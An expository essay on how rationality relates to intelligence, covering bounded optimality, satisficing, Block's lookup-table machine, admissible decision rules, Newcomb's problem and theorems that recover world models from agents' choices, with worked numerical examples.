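A perfectly rational agent, the economist's ideal, takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed so far. It must choose without delay, though it need not know everything. Choosing takes computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments.

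Calculative rationality requires an agent to return, eventually rather than instantly, the choice that would have been rational when it started thinking. AI researchers worked with this standard for decades, partly because John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought they should find out what programs could do in principle before worrying about speed. Its weakness is that it ignores when the answer arrives. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, in which case it loses every tournament game because its clock runs out.

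An agent has metalevel rationality if, for each decision, it carries out the best possible combination of calculations and action, taking into account the time and computation that the calculations use. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality and suggested how a chess program might approximate it.

### Whether to think for longer

Suppose a chess player thinks that move A is worth 0.55, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1. Move B looks slightly worse, but a deeper search has a 20% chance of showing that B is worth 0.80 and an 80% chance of showing that it is worth only 0.40. The search would use clock time worth 0.02.

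If the search favours B, the player plays B. If it doesn't, the player still has A. The value of searching is therefore

$$\underbrace{0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.55}_{\text{best move after searching}} - \underbrace{0.55}_{\text{best move now}} - \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{cost}} = 0.60 - 0.55 - 0.02 = 0.03.$$

The player should search. If the time were worth more than 0.05, it would be better to play A immediately.

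A calculation has value in this sense only if it might change the choice. If the search could raise the estimate for B to at most 0.50, the player would play A whatever the result, and would have wasted 0.02. Russell points out that chess players rarely work out how they would beat a stupid reply, since the opponent probably won't make one. He wrote programs that used this kind of reasoning to decide which lines of play to examine, with very good results.

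However, the player also needs to know the figure of 20%. If estimating it takes time worth 0.04, the player ends up 0.01 worse off than by playing A at once. Deciding whether to make that estimate takes time too. Russell and Subramanian say that choosing what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

Chess programmers use simple rules to decide what to calculate, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to look. These rules work well, but metalevel rationality can't justify them, because in almost any position some other set of calculations would have led to a better move in the same time.

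### From the best action to the best program

Russell's solution was to change the question. If a system can't calculate what it should do, there is no good answer to what it should do. There is an answer to which program it should have. A machine $M$ with limited speed and memory can run only a limited set of programs, $S_M$. As Russell and Subramanian define it, a bounded-optimal program $p^*$ is one that does at least as well as any other in the set:

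$$V_M(p^*) \ge V_M(p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } S_M.$$

$V_M(p)$ is the expected score of program $p$ running on machine $M$, averaged over the environments it may face and weighted by their probabilities. The score depends on what the machine does at each moment. While the machine is still computing, it takes no action and the environment keeps changing.

Some program always meets this standard, because a finite set always has a best member. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it could hold any of $2^{67\text{ million}}$ programs. Most of these can't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result in tournaments, though nobody knows which. The difficult calculation now falls to the designer, who has to search for a good program. But the designer can do this before the clock starts, and the program then benefits in every game.

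Russell and Subramanian found the best programs for some very simple machines. One is a mail sorter that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and choose bins with expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a letter arrives every six seconds, the best program is the 5-second procedure, because it has the highest expected score of those that finish in time.

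Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time for 30% of letters, so its expected score is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The 5-second procedure finishes in time for half of them and scores 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure before the 5-second one provides an answer if the letter arrives early, but it delays the better answer, so the expected score is still 0.25. No other sequence of the three does better.

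Judging programs instead of actions changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the 5-second procedure reads a badly written 7 as a 1. If the image contained enough information to tell them apart, a perfectly rational agent would have chosen a different bin. But a program careful enough to read that digit correctly might be too slow for many other letters, so the sorter may have the best program it could have even though it chose the wrong bin. Russell and Subramanian compare this with a change in moral philosophy, where some utilitarians began looking for the general rule with the best consequences instead of the best individual act.

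### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon had been studying the same problem since the 1950s under the name of bounded rationality. His best-known idea is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level, and then stopping.

Suppose someone looking for a flat gives each one a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and each viewing takes time worth 2 points. The best aspiration level is 80. Someone who has found a flat worth exactly 80 has a 20% chance that the next one will be better, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain from another viewing is 2 points, equal to the value of the time it takes. If each viewing took time worth only half a point, the best level would be 90.

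A satisficer doesn't have to do this calculation, but one who sets the aspiration level badly will stop searching too early or too late. A separate objection, from Russell and Subramanian, is that research on satisficing adjusted this level but left the rest of the agent's design alone. A flat-hunter might gain much more by reading the advertisements first and skipping most of the viewings than by adjusting the level.

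The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use a similar idea to explain how people think. Their method, resource-rational analysis, starts with a problem the mind has to solve and assumes a set of mental operations that each take some time and effort. Researchers then work out which strategy best balances good results against the time and effort it takes, and compare it with what people do. For example, people who start from an arbitrary number when estimating a quantity tend to end up too close to it. If each adjustment away from that number takes effort, stopping early may be the best strategy. The Edge essay similarly suggests that when people depart from the classical ideal, researchers may be comparing them with the wrong standard.

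Allowing for limited time and computation can excuse too much. Russell remarks that with enough assumptions, one can show that people's so-called mistakes come from a program well designed for human hardware. The same could be done for Gemini, which measured each block only once before building its towers. Take the blocks of 9.0 and 9.5 cm, and suppose that each reading subtracts 3% of the value of picking the taller one. A second reading of both blocks would subtract 6%, but would raise the chance of picking correctly only from about 65% to 71%, slightly less than 6 points. One reading of each block is then optimal. If each reading subtracts only 0.1%, stopping after one is a serious mistake. Whether the same behaviour is optimal or a serious mistake therefore depends entirely on the loss assumed for each reading.

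In the other half of that experiment, the models only had to report a height, yet they took more readings per block, which a fixed cost per reading doesn't explain. Giving accuracy more weight in that task could explain it, but this would be another assumption chosen to fit the result. Costs explain an error only if researchers measure them separately or use them to predict something new. The account of people's estimates predicts that the error should shrink when accuracy is rewarded more and grow when time is more costly.

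### Wang's dispute with Legg and Hutter

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited speed and memory, has to deal with new tasks whenever they turn up, and can't refuse a task because of its content.

Wang's "insufficient" is stronger than Simon's "bounded". A pocket calculator's memory is limited but sufficient for every sum it accepts, so the calculator isn't intelligent by Wang's definition. "Adaptation" means changing in response to past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. Wang accepts that a fixed program often beats an intelligent system in a stable environment. He also thinks it's fair to stop calling a problem an AI problem once a computer can solve it by a known method,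 because it then needs only computation.

All this takes Wang's notion a long way from the score sense of intelligence, because a system can adapt constantly and still score badly.

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to mention limited resources in the definition of intelligence. If every possible machine has limited resources, there is no need to say so. If someone discovered how to build machines without such limits, it would be odd to deny that such powerful machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter do care about efficiency, meaning the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, but they treat it as separate from intelligence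 itself.

Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, explicit or not. People also don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by examining every possibility and picking the best, which is more or less what AIXI does. In *Intelligence under restriction*, Wang adds that systems with limited and unlimited resources are fundamentally different, and that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it more like an unlimited one.

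A result from game theory partly supports this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When players with unlimited reasoning play a fixed number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium, the only outcome where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' memories are small enough for the number of rounds. So a memory limit can change what good players do, not only how well they do it. With enough memory, betrayal becomes the only equilibrium again, so in this game the limited players come to resemble the unlimited ones.

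Legg and Hutter's formal model weakens their claim that the limits are superfluous, because its environment waits for each action however long the policy takes to compute it. A program that needs a century per move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second each. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by letting the environment keep changing while the machine thinks. Slow thinking then lowers the score, so the definition of intelligence doesn't need a separate clause about resources. The clever rat would score the same as a human, and anyone interested in its efficiency could measure that separately.

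This answers Wang on time and memory, but his requirement of openness is harder to meet. Bounded optimality needs a probability for each environment, and nobody can list all the tasks that a person will face. Wang also objects that NARS, a reasoning system he designed, doesn't select a program from a given set, because it builds a new process for each problem as it runs. That objection seems weaker, because NARS is itself a program that runs on a machine, so it belongs to the set of programs that the definition ranks.

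### Two sorters, two machines

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, defines the most basic level of intelligence as what the mind of a rational agent yields, and allows real systems to approximate it. In *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?*, Wei Dai asked whether a theory of bounded rationality, if there is one, would be the same as a theory of general intelligence. Bounded optimality looks like a good candidate for both theories.

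Once the machine, the environments and the metric are fixed, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected score. Ranking programs on that machine by intelligence, measured by expected score, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how close they come to bounded optimality.

The two orders can differ when the machines do. Suppose the post office buys a second mail sorter that runs twice as fast, so that each procedure takes half as long. Letters still arrive at random within ten seconds. The expected scores are:

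| Procedure | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2-second | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second | 0.21 | 0.455 |

If the engineers copy the 5-second procedure to the new machine without checking, the new sorter scores 0.375 and the old one 0.25. The new sorter is more intelligent when intelligence is measured by score. But the old sorter is better by the standard of bounded optimality, because it does as well as its machine allows, while the new one gets only 82% of the score it could get with the 7-second procedure.

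Russell and Subramanian have a looser standard that is less sensitive to hardware. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They construct a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. In an example with the same three procedures, this program on a machine four times as fast always has an answer at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine. The standard still judges a program by what others could do on a given machine, and it doesn't put the two sorters on one scale of intelligence.

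People also have to decide what counts as the machine and what counts as the program. If the machine is a set of computer chips, a language model's parameters are part of the program, and the question is whether other parameters would do better. If the machine includes the parameters, only the prompt and the surrounding software can vary. Under this second definition, the standard harness was not the best program for GPT-6 Astra, which did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter.

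Bounded optimality ranks systems that share a machine, so comparing systems on different machines also requires a score. Bounded optimality also doesn't establish that a system is instrumentally rational, meaning that it serves its own goals. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't have to represent it, or even think. The old mail sorter, for example, has no preference between bins, even though it has the best program its machine can run.

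## Can a lawful process be more intelligent without being rational?

The old mail sorter gets its score because the address on a letter reliably shows where the letter belongs. Its program responds to addresses in a regular way but has no beliefs about letters. If a system like this outscores one that reasons well, it seems to be more intelligent without being rational.

Everything, including a stone rolling downhill and a person making a terrible decision, is lawful in the sense that it obeys the laws of physics, so this sense adds nothing to the question. In a much stricter sense, a system is lawful if its beliefs follow the laws of probability and its choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Such a system is rational by definition, so the answer is trivially no. In a more interesting sense between these two, a process is lawful if it succeeds by more than luck because it responds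 in a regular way to regularities in the world, whether or not it reasons about them.

The wiki entry *Lawful Intelligence* (Yudkowsky and Grognor) describes intelligence as a product of order rather than chaos, and holds that even creativity is lawful. Randomness can be useful without contradicting this view. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a case that amounts to a machine with no memory passing through two rooms that look identical but require different actions to get through. The machine never gets out if it always does the same thing when it sees the same thing, but it is certain to get out eventually if it picks actions at random. This works only because the rooms respond to the same actions every time, so the random machine is still exploiting a regularity.

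### The argument for "yes"

The argument that a lawful process can be more intelligent without being rational has four premises:

1. A process can succeed by more than luck without reasoning, because it responds in a regular way to regularities in the world.
2. A system's intelligence depends on how well its decisions score on a stated metric over a stated range of environments, and not on how it produces them.
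3. A process that doesn't reason can outscore another system, even one that is rational.
4. A process that doesn't reason isn't rational.

If all four are true, a lawful process can be more intelligent than another system without being rational.

### Moths and Bayes' rule

Natural selection is an example for the first premise. Suppose soot has darkened the trees in a wood where 20% of the moths are dark. Birds eat the moths they can see, so 90% of the dark moths survive to breed but only 15% of the pale ones do. As a result, 60% of the survivors are dark. The same arithmetic took the mechanic's estimate of a failing battery from 20% to 60% after one red light. If the offspring resemble their parents, 90% of the next survivors will be dark, just as a second red light would have raised the mechanic's estimate to 90%.

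In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky calls evolution a "rational physical process" because it can be viewed as an imperfect approximation of Bayes' rule. It can be viewed this way because such a process undergoes a lasting change that depends on something it encounters and, since the world is regular, the change sometimes enables later success. A perfectly rational reasoner could understand why the process works and choose to copy it.

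The success can't be an accident, so for physical processes Yudkowsky requires a goal state that appears with some regularity across different kinds of system. Successful reproduction qualifies because it occurs in very different organisms and explains much of their complexity, but the motion of stars has no comparable state.

Yudkowsky's other two definitions are narrower. He defines intelligent systems as those that achieve non-accidental success by using an internal model of parts of reality. He defines rationality as, roughly, the degree to which human reasoning, especially deliberate reasoning about beliefs, consistently follows Bayes' rule. Natural selection has no internal model of trees or birds, unless one counts the proportion of dark moths as a model of the bark. So in his terms evolution is in a sense rational without being intelligent, which is nearly the reverse of the argument's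 conclusion.

The score definition gives a different answer, because it doesn't require a model. If the metric is the share of moths that survive, the score with sooty trees is 30% in the first generation, 60% in the second and about 83% in the third. A population that stayed half dark and half pale would score 52.5% in every generation, so selection does better from the second generation onwards.

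Now suppose the trees alternate between dark and pale each generation. Selection makes 60% of the moths dark just in time for pale trees, and then returns the figure to 20% just in time for dark ones. Survival alternates between 30% and 45%, always worse than the fixed mixture. A breeder who noticed the pattern and released only moths of the right colour would get 90%. Selection succeeds lawfully when the past resembles the future, and it has no way to use a pattern as simple as "every other year". The first premise is true, but the score again depends heavily on the range of environments. (Anyone who denies that evolution makes decisions will say that it has no score in this sense at all. That depends on whether it is an agent.)

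### A tape with every conversation on it

The second premise makes a system's inner workings irrelevant to its intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block gives the best-known argument against this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He criticises the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He says "capacity" so that the definition also covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

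Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are sensible. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each later remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine could hold a sensible conversation for an hour on anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

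Nobody could build this machine. If the questioner could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the tape would need replies for $10^{60}$ different series of remarks, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument doesn't require the machine to be practical, because an imaginary case can be a counterexample to a definition.

One objection is that all programs owe their intelligence to their programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people have their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. Another objection is that judging a system by its insides is chauvinism, since Martians might think very differently from humans. Block agrees that such Martians could be intelligent. He rules out only one kind of processing and doesn't require any particular kind,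 though he admits he can't say exactly what richness the machine lacks. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it isn't intelligent.

Block's argument weakens the second premise less than it seems to, because he says he is using "intelligent" to mean roughly that something has thought or reason, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. The machine can lack thought and still score very high on a metric of sensible replies. Chollet's measure comes closer to Block's verdict, since it scores a system lower if it starts with the whole solution.

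The machine isn't a clear case of intelligence without rationality, though. Suppose someone asks it for the chance of rain and then mentions that the barometer is falling. A sensible person would raise the estimate, so the machine's next reply does too. The machine is both intelligent and rational if judged by its replies, and neither if judged by how it produces them. It counts as intelligent but not rational only if people judge its intelligence from the outside and its rationality from the inside. The second and fourth premises depend on this difference. Using different standards for different words is fine, but much of the argument's surprising conclusion comes from that choice.

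### Perfect play

A game is solved when someone has worked out how it ends if neither player makes a mistake. In one simple solved game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. They start by taking one counter, which leaves 20. If the other player then takes two, leaving 18, the first player takes two more to leave 16.

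A device can do this with four rules. It divides the number of counters by four and takes the remainder, or takes one counter if there is no remainder. When it plays first, it beats everybody. A newcomer might think carefully, draw sensible conclusions from the moves so far and still lose every game. This supports the third premise as long as the range of environments contains only this game, since the device would be useless at anything else.

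Even here, perfect play doesn't always get the highest score. Suppose it is the device's turn with eight counters left, which is a losing position against a good opponent. But its opponent is a novice who always takes as many counters as possible. The device takes one, the novice takes three, and the device faces four counters and loses. A player who had noticed the novice's habit would take three, leaving five. The novice would take three again, and the player would take the last two. Both the device and this player are perfect by the usual definition, since neither throws away a winning position. But the player has a true belief about the opponent and uses it to win a game the device loses.

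Block gives a chess example in which the skill behind a player's moves comes from his opponents. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game with the second, copies the second's reply in his game with the first, and so on. He either wins one game and loses the other or draws both, so he always gets one point from the two games, although an ordinary club player would probably get none.

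Judged only by such pairs of games, Jones is an excellent chess player. A single game against one grandmaster would show that he isn't. Jones may even be quite rational, if his goal was to impress people and he knew he couldn't do it by playing chess well. The example also shows that the second premise needs a wide range of environments, because a high score in a narrow range may only measure someone else's skill.

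### The dominated crop

The third premise gets more general support from a theorem in statistics. Suppose a farmer has three crops to choose from, and the yield depends on whether the summer is dry or wet. The last column gives the expected yield when a wet summer has a 90% chance:

| Crop | Dry summer | Wet summer | Expected yield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 12 | 1 | 2.1 |

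Y dominates X because it is better in both kinds of summer. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it, so Y and Z are admissible and X isn't. A Bayes rule has the best expected result for some prior, an assignment of probabilities to the states. Y is a Bayes rule for anyone who thinks the chance of a dry summer is below $9/11$, or about 82%, and Z is one for anyone who thinks it is higher. No prior makes X the best choice, since it always yields one less than Y.

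Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under certain conditions, whatever rule a person uses, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a neater version for problems with finitely many states: a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

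The theorem has to allow rules that involve tossing a coin. Suppose a fourth crop, W, yields 10.5 in a dry summer and 5 in a wet one. Neither Y nor Z dominates it. But a farmer who tosses a coin to choose between Y and Z has an expected yield of 11 in a dry summer and 5.5 in a wet one. This beats W in both, so no prior makes W the best choice.

A coherent farmer can still do worse than an incoherent one, just as the incoherent forecasts of rain outscored coherent ones. A farmer who is 95% sure of a dry summer and plants Z is coherent, but if wet summers have a 90% chance, Z yields only 2.1 on average, while the dominated X yields 9. Rougier warns that an admissible rule needn't dominate an inadmissible one. Y is the rule that dominates X, and the theorem gives no reason to favour Z.

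A person who doesn't know which rule dominates theirs may reasonably keep using the one they have. Statisticians, for example, still widely use maximum likelihood, which estimates a quantity by choosing the value that makes the data most probable, even though Stein discovered that another estimator sometimes dominates it. Rougier also points out that a better rule is clearly preferable only if it takes about as much effort to compute as the current one.

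The farmer who planted Z might have been entirely rational. Perhaps a usually reliable forecast gave a 90% chance of a dry summer. If such forecasts are well calibrated, Z will average 10.9 over all the years with that forecast, compared with 10 for Y and 9 for X. X beats Z by a wide margin only over a range of occasions when the forecast is misleading. Rationality has the advantage when the evidence is good, much as selection does when the trees stay the same colour.

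Admissible rules and Bayes rules match less closely outside such simple problems. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, explain that when there are infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule unless strong mathematical conditions hold. Some Bayes rules are also inadmissible. For example, a farmer certain of a dry summer would be indifferent between Z and a crop that yields 12 and 0, although Z dominates it. Duanmu and colleagues restore the match by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

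### Irrationality rewarded

The farmer's choice of crop doesn't affect the weather. In Newcomb's problem, however, a predictor sets up the situation based on its prediction of a person's choice. The person may take both a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

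Some philosophers argue that it is rational to take both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either there or not, and in either case taking both adds \$1,000. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get \$900,000 on average and people who take both get \$101,000. Taking one box yields more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

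In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) defend taking both boxes. They accept that this usually leaves a person poorer, and conclude that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis agrees, arguing that people who take both boxes never had a choice about becoming millionaires, because there was no million for them to take.

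If taking both boxes is rational, Newcomb's problem provides the strongest support for the third premise. A simple device that always takes one box scores nearly nine times as much as a rational person, and this isn't luck, because it would happen again over the next hundred games.

Yudkowsky rejects this in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* because "rational agents should win". He argues that the predictor responds only to what people will choose, not to how they reason. Anyone can take one box, so people who take both shouldn't call themselves more rational while envying others only for their choice. Yudkowsky quotes a reply by the philosopher James Joyce, who defends taking both boxes. Joyce says that Rachel, who takes both, can wish she were the type of person who takes one, because that type finds a million dollars waiting. In his view, she is wishing for the other person's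 options without approving of their choice.

Both sides agree that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that can change its own program and expects to play the game would rewrite itself to take one box. The disagreement therefore matters less to people who design systems, since they choose a policy before the predictor examines it.

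Lewis tried to show that the other side has the same problem. He imagined a predictor that rewards whatever choice is irrational by the standards of people who take one box. But the story contradicts itself. Those people think a choice is rational if making it is good evidence that they will get the money. Once the predictor announces that a choice will bring a million, that choice becomes rational by their standard, so the predictor can't reward it for being irrational. Lewis concluded that the two sides had reached a standoff.

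Other rewards don't depend on choices. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a hypothetical demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities are above a minimum. Both sides can agree that people would be better off irrational in that case. Yudkowsky also accepts that a being could reward only those who choose by a silly procedure, such as picking the last option in alphabetical order. But these cases don't support the third premise, because the score definition counts only the quality of decisions, and having a brain that the demon leaves alone is a different kind of advantage, like having working legs.

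How to score Newcomb's problem is less clear. In Legg and Hutter's model, an environment responds only to what the agent has done so far. The opaque box is full in one environment and empty in another, and taking both boxes earns \$1,000 more in each. The policy of taking one box can score higher only if the range of environments includes some that respond to the policy itself. So even people who agree to define intelligence by scores need to decide whether a prediction of a choice counts as part of the environment's response to that choice.

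If "rational" means "doing whatever wins", no policy can do better than the rational one by the rational agent's own values, so the third premise fails for those values. The premise can still be true by someone else's metric, as with the paperclip maximiser and the staples. Yudkowsky acknowledges that rationality can't be defined both as winning and as following Bayesian decision theory. He would give up Bayes if following it systematically led to worse results because of the choices alone.

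### A model hidden in the choices

The fourth premise has seemed true so far because the device with the counters has no beliefs, so it can't have rational ones. But the device plays only one game. Perhaps a system that does well at enough different tasks must have something like beliefs about the world.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove this with their good regulator theorem (1970), in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator could meet that condition by responding to every state in the same way, which would hardly make it a model of anything.

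Richens and colleagues prove a more informative theorem about policies that receive a goal as well as a history. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A policy has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that anyone who knows such a policy can work out approximately how the environment behaves.

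The method is to offer the system bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Researchers give it a goal, and it chooses whether to press a blue or a red button before pushing the door ten times. If it presses blue, it achieves the goal if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it presses red, it achieves the goal if the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, red has a 65% chance of success. When $k$ is 7, blue has a 62% chance. A robot that makes good choices will therefore switch from red to blue between 6 and 7, and researchers can infer from this that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door.

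If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. With a failure rate of 90%, goals of depth 901 give the same bound. We can therefore still learn a lot about the world from a policy that usually fails where the best one would succeed, if its goals are deep enough.

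The theorem doesn't assume that the system satisfies any axioms of rational choice. It requires an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that never change. The system must be able to see which state it is in and must have at least two actions. Its policy must be deterministic, so the system can't choose at random.

Rare events are an exception in practice. If pushing the door sets off an alarm one time in a thousand, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% allow an error of almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability, so the robot could behave as if there were no alarm.

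Short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action, are also an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. A robot that has one move to open a door only has to choose whichever of pushing and pulling is more likely to work. Pushing is the right choice if it works 70% of the time and pulling 20%, and also if the figures are 7% and 2%.

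Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### The 2026 extensions

Cifuentes extended the theorem to systems that choose at random and to systems that can't fully observe their environment. The extended version requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons has at least half the best possible chance of success whatever the value of $k$, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door.

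Cifuentes also found much simpler bets for systems that don't choose at random. Suppose the robot would rather bet that the door will open three times in a row than that it will stay shut once, but wouldn't if the door had to open four times in a row. If its choices are perfect, $p^3 \ge 1-p \ge p^4$, so the probability $p$ that the door opens is between about 68% and 72%.

Surprisingly, the theorem also holds for systems that can't see their surroundings, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states. Once the robot has made its first choice, it can achieve them by moving at random until it happens to reach the door enough times. It may succeed without ever knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the robot could observe, a perfect robot might not need to know how the door behaves. The result might also fail if the robot had to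 succeed quickly.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different assumption by requiring the system to do well only on average over a set of test goals. If one bet has a 65% chance of winning and the other 35%, a system that loses no more than 5% of the best possible score can pick the worse bet at most about 11% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it can pick the worse bet every time and lose only 4%. To score well, a system therefore needs to distinguish between possibilities only where the difference affects its score enough. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that a system must make distinctions its goals never test.

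Nayebi shows that when a system can't see everything, good average scores require a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs. This memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses a related problem. Earlier theorems extract the model by giving the policy different goals, or by telling it which environment it is in, and seeing how it responds. Without this information, any information the system has about its situation must be in the memory it builds from its own experience.

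### Is an encoded model a belief?

The 70% is in the robot's choices in the sense that a researcher can calculate it from them. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show what the system knows or whether it uses the model, for instance to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" has no settled meaning and that people can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one.

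An observer can attribute beliefs far more freely than this. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl et al., 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs that it updates as its sensors receive input. The observer decides what counts as good regulation, and another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system. The beliefs may also be trivial. If a heater is always on and happens to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the temperature is in that range.

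The model that Richens and colleagues extract has more content, because it has to match the real environment within a known error. One way it still falls short of rational belief is that its estimates don't have to be coherent. Since each one can be slightly wrong, a researcher might extract a 72% chance that the door will open and a 31% chance that it will stay shut, which add up to 103%. The discrepancy must shrink as the robot gets better at longer goals, but it needn't disappear.

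The estimates also don't have to respond to evidence. Suppose someone oils the door, and it now opens 95% of the time. A robot with a fixed set of responses might keep betting as if the figure were 70%, however often it saw the door open. The theorem allows this because it covers only environments whose probabilities stay the same. To do well with both the original door and the oiled one, without being told which it has, the robot would need to keep track of what had happened so far. That is much closer to updating a belief, and it is roughly what Nayebi's results about memory require.

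Even a robot that did all this could be a version of Block's machine, with a tape that lists the right action for every goal and every history. The theorems apply to it as to any other policy, so researchers could extract an accurate model from its choices. Anyone who agrees with Block will say that the tape contains its programmers' beliefs and the machine has none of its own. For them, the fourth premise holds, and the machine is a lawful process that scores very high without being rational.

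Anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour will say that the machine has beliefs, and that these beliefs become more accurate as it succeeds at harder goals. On this view, the fourth premise becomes less plausible as the range of tasks grows, and the clearest examples of intelligence without rationality are narrow systems like the device with the counters.

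## How intelligence and rationality go together in people and language models

The device with the counters is an extreme case, but people can also be strong in intelligence and weak in rationality. In a 2017 review of a book on the subject, Ritchie mentions Isaac Newton, who experimented with alchemy, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who investigated fairies. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" in 1993 for a failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. He has since tried to measure how often people are strong in one and weak in the other.

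### The price of a ball

A bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents because it is the first number that comes to mind. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost \$1.10 and the two together would cost \$1.20. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, note that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong when the psychologist Shane Frederick asked them. These students could surely do the arithmetic, so most probably didn't stop to check.

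Stanovich explains such errors by dividing the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind consists of processes that run automatically when triggered, and it produces the answer of 10 cents. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one and work out what follows from it. Stanovich thinks tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) mainly measure this capacity. The reflective mind includes a person's goals and thinking habits, such as questioning a first answer. The students had enough algorithmic capacity but didn't use it.

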